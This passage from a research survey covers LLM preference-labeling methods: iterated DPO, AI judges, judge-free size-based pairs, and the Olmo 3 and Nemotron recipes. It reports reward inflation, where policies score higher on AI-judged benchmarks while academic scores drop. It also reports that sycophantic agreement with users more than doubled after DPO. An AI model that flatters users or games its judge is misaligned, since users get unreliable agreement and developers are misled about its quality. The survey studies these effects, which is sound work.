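Most of the extra gain from iterating appeared on the two benchmarks scored by a GPT-4 model. On the two with answer keys, the iterated model was about level with one-shot DPO. Dong and colleagues also mention a version that reached 44.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7% on Arena-Hard, but its scores on academic benchmarks dropped significantly, so they presented the other model after comparing outputs by hand. This pattern is reward inflation. A developer relying only on the judge-scored benchmarks would have released the worse model.

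Responses also grew much longer over the loop, and the researchers had to test a length penalty. The reward model's scores had an average correlation with length of only 0.06, against 0.19 for an older public reward model, so a slight preference for length in the labeler was apparently enough to cause the growth.

### How much the labeler matters

Lambert and colleagues had five judges label responses to the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, trained a policy on each set of labels, and averaged the results over a dozen benchmarks.

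| Judge | Average score | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 56.9 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 18.6 |

The whole range is 0.7 points. The researchers chose GPT-4o mainly because it was easy to use, cheaper per request and fast in batches. But the test was easy for the judges because the responses came from models of very different strength, so many pairs had an obvious winner. A refresh round, by contrast, has to rank responses from a single policy.

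Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, tested judges on that harder kind of pair. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge, RISE, on about 40,000 examples. GPT-4o wrote the first set of worked judgments, and they kept only those that matched the known answer regardless of the order of the two responses. Where GPT-4o failed, they sampled several judgments from their partly trained judge and used DPO to train it to favor the correct ones.

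The researchers then compared RISE with GPT-4o as the labeler for one round of DPO on an internal model. The policy wrote 16 responses per prompt, the judge compared them in a knockout tournament, and the two best and two worst became training pairs. On AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark scored out of 10, the policy's score rose from 7.20 to 7.40 with GPT-4o's labels and to 7.60 with RISE's. GPT-4o also scored the benchmark, so any bias toward its own judgments should have favored the policy trained on its labels. But this is a single comparison on an unidentified model, and the 0.2 gap could be due to chance.

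Errors in public preference data can also go unnoticed for a long time. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) checked five open datasets, including Tülu 3's, with a separate reward model. In four of the five, the reward model preferred the chosen response in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The fifth contains only code, where mistakes are easier to spot. The paper also combined pairs that passed several quality filters into a new dataset. It was 30% smaller than Tülu 3's, and models trained on it scored higher on key benchmarks.

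A disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong. By the earlier calculation for two human labelers, two sides that were each right about 85% of the time and made independent errors would agree about 75% of the time. The check also wasn't fully independent, because Dong and colleagues trained the reward model, which comes from *RLHF Workflow*, on a mix that included UltraFeedback, one of the audited datasets. The model may have missed errors that it learned from those labels.

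### Preference pairs without a judge

If the judge's identity is unimportant because the pairs have an obvious winner, a developer might not need a judge. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this on Tülu 3 in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They kept its starting model and prompts but used no labeler. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every preferred response, and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. They estimated that the GPT-4o labels in the original recipe cost about $10,000, or nearly four cents per prompt. One human label per prompt would have cost about $180,000 at Lee and colleagues' estimate of 67 cents per label.

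The judge-free data raised the policy's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, about the same as the 63.0 reached with Tülu 3's own preference data, even though the 3B model was no better than the policy it was used to train. Training the policy to imitate weak responses directly usually made it worse. According to Geng and colleagues, DPO learns from the difference between the two responses, so the preferred response only has to be better than the other one.

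GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of these pairs. Replacing the rule's labels with GPT-4o's lowered the average slightly, to 62.9. Changing a fifth of the labels therefore barely changed the average, though scores on some individual tests changed more. The TruthfulQA score was 62.4 with GPT-4o's labels and 57.7 with the size rule. Geng and colleagues describe the results as similar except on AlpacaEval 2.

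Geng and colleagues found that the size of the quality gap between the preferred and rejected responses mattered more than the labels. They built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the quality of each model's responses. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 on the five-point scale, then leveled off. Two datasets that paired strong models, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the policy worse. This is a concern for refresh loops, where both responses come from the same policy and the gap tends to shrink, as it did in the Temporal Self-Rewarding experiment.

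A small experiment shows that the method can also exaggerate stylistic habits. Llama-3.2-3B normally wrote about six bold section headings per response. The researchers trained it on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two. Training the model to imitate the three-heading responses lowered the count to 4.4, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 81. The pairs favor more headings but set no upper limit. Any habit that distinguishes a larger model from a smaller one, such as a confident tone, would presumably be amplified in the same way, because the method uses no judge that could penalize it.

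### Olmo 3 and the releases that followed

The Allen Institute for AI adopted this method in its next major release. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, whose DPO data pairs responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B on 200,000 prompts. The developers dropped the judge because the Tülu 3 pipeline needs a varied pool of models, and few open models published their full reasoning. Further fine-tuning on the Qwen3 32B responses also made the model worse, but the same responses were useful when paired with much weaker ones.

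For the 32-billion-parameter model, DPO raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest from 66.2% to 70.7% and the AlpacaEval 2 score from 69.1% to 78.6%. It lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, from 83.9% to 80.6%.

The data for the non-reasoning version, Olmo 3 Instruct, combines both methods. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 pairs built by model size, 125,000 labeled by a GPT judge, and 10,000 from longer conversations. According to *Olmo 3*, the two main kinds of pair gave complementary gains.

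The same 2026 study found that the rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement with whatever the user has claimed, more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on the size-based pairs produced more of it than training only on the GPT-labeled pairs. The size-based pairs avoided the judge's biases but passed on the larger model's habits.

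*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reuses the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. At first, DPO lowered accuracy below that of the fine-tuned starting model, although the same recipe had not harmed an ordinary dense model. DPO raised accuracy after the developers switched off two mechanisms that balance the load among the experts. The developers did not refresh the data, which included no responses from the policy in training and no new labels.

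### Judges during reinforcement learning

Olmo 3 uses a frozen judge in reinforcement learning, though not in the preceding DPO stage. About a fifth of the 105,000 prompts are general chat, and Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning switched off, scores the policy's responses to them from 0 to 1, sometimes against a reference answer. Programs check the mathematics, code and instruction-following tasks. The developers also removed the KL penalty and report that this did not cause overoptimization.

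Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred responses in DPO and then judged the policy that had learned from them. Li and colleagues found that judges favor models trained on the judges' own answers. It is reasonable to suspect a similar bias in Qwen3 32B's judgments, but this is an inference from Li and colleagues' experiment, not a finding of the Olmo developers.

The first release trained for 750 steps and a later one, Olmo 3.1, for 2,300. Over the extra steps, accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 72.5% to 78.1%, and the score on IFBench, a harder instruction-following test, rose from 47.6% to 68.1%. AlpacaEval 2 fell from 74.2% to 69.1%, the same score as before DPO. Most of the prompts reward checkable skills, and training on them may have reduced conversational quality. The policy may also have moved toward responses that Qwen3 32B rates more highly than AlpacaEval's judge does. The published scores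 are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

NVIDIA trains a much larger judge before using it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) starts from Qwen3-235B and trains it with reinforcement learning to compare responses, using NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 preference data, a subset of human votes from Chatbot Arena and a synthetic safety set. The judge's accuracy on public tests rose steadily during this training. People still contribute labels, but they label other models' responses in advance, and the judge then applies the preferences it learned to the policy's responses.

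*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of judge and compares every pair of responses to a prompt, which would mean 120 comparisons for 16 responses. The developers adjust the reward for length and add a bonus for responses that are both good and concise, which they credit with limiting the growth in response length. Lamparth and colleagues found that a simpler length penalty replaced long answers with overconfident ones, so response length alone would not show whether this correction had side effects.

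For tasks without an answer key, some recipes have a model grade each response against a rubric. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses a frozen copy of the initial policy as the grader. The reward is the share of rubric items a response satisfies, minus 1 if the response breaks the format or its solution exceeds 750 words. Asking the grader to list weaknesses before grading made it stricter and brought its judgments closer to those of Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, but the grader still starts with all of the initial policy's misconceptions.

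*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead trains a smaller grader before the policy run. Several frontier models score each response on each criterion, and the grader learns to reproduce the median. If three models give 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the grader learns 0.8. Taking the median removes one model's outlying score but not an error that most of the models share. Goel and colleagues found that stronger models share more errors.

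*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded rewards as a now-standard stage of training. The paper trains one NVIDIA model on five sets of expert-built tasks from the data company Surge AI, one set at a time, with no KL penalty. Training on the software engineering tasks raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%. In recipes like this one, people design the tasks before training starts and do not compare the policy's latest responses.

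### What developers disclose

These details are available because the developers chose to publish them. Lambert and colleagues noted that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data as of November 20, 2024. Djuhera and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most frontier models still came without their preference pairs. Their audit could cover only open datasets, so nobody outside the companies can measure the error rate in the closed ones.

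Both observations concern data. A company can describe its labelers without releasing any labeled pairs, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2's critic and Meta did for its social chat models. But these descriptions rarely include the details an outsider would need to assess a refresh loop, which are the share of labels that came from people, whether anyone labeled the newest responses, how often the judge changed, and how its agreement with people changed from round to round.

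Meta's five rounds for Llama 2 and Anthropic's weekly updates in 2022 show that large companies can sustain repeated rounds, but people supplied the labels. These examples don't show how far the companies have since handed labeling to AI judges, or whether closed laboratories run much longer loops with them.

### Why open loops are short

The table lists how each recipe gets its preference signal. "Continuous" means that the judge scores new responses at every step of reinforcement learning.

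| Recipe | Who writes the responses | Who labels them | Rounds | Does the labeler change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF Workflow | The policy | Reward model fitted to public data | 3 | No |
| Tülu 3, DPO | Mostly other models | GPT-4o | 1 | No |
| Delta learning | Two small models | Nobody (model size decides) | 1 | No labeler |
| Olmo 3 Think, DPO | Two Qwen3 models | Nobody (model size decides) | 1 | No labeler |
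| Olmo 3 Think, chat tasks in reinforcement learning | The policy | Qwen3 32B | Continuous | No |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | The policy | Judge trained on human and synthetic data | Continuous | Trained beforehand |
| AI co-scientists | The policy | Frozen copy of the initial policy | Continuous | No |

The cost of labels is one reason for the single round of DPO. Training the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 with DPO took ten hours on eight NVIDIA H100 processors. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that is $240, compared with about $10,000 for the labels. At the same rate, the 70-billion-parameter run would cost about $3,650. Labels would therefore have been most of the cost of a second round with GPT-4o. The open recipes that avoid this cost use either a reward model that developers can run themselves or no labeler.

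Fixed pairs are also easier to share. Instella's developers could reuse the Olmo 3 data because it doesn't depend on a specific policy. Pairs sampled from one policy are on-policy only for that policy, and only until its next update. Each extra round would multiply the experiments needed to tune a recipe. The first reinforcement learning run for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 15 days, and evaluation alone used 10% to 20% of the computing budget while the team was developing its recipe.

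Retraining the judge is harder still, because the developer needs correct labels for the policy's new responses. For mathematics and code, open projects can get these labels from an automatic checker, but Hong and colleagues' experiment with Cooper suggests that using the checker alone works almost as well as retraining a judge. For essays and advice, they would need people to supply the labels. A frozen judge also keeps scores comparable between experiments, which helps a team testing dozens of settings.

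Published recipes provide little evidence about long loops. The longest preference loop in the table has three rounds, and its design would not show the compounding that theory predicts. Dong and colleagues kept the original model as the reference, so their loop matches the version of the theory section's toy model in which the labeler's bias counts only once. Its success is not evidence that a loop measuring the penalty from the latest policy is safe.

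The continuous stages are longer, but they mix judged tasks with checkable ones or report only a few benchmarks, many of them scored by another language model. Developers also publish their best checkpoints. Dong and colleagues' algorithm returns the policy from the round that does best on a validation set, and the Olmo 3 developers stopped DPO early because results got worse with too much data. Both are sensible ways to build a model, but they leave out the part of the run where a judge's errors would appear.
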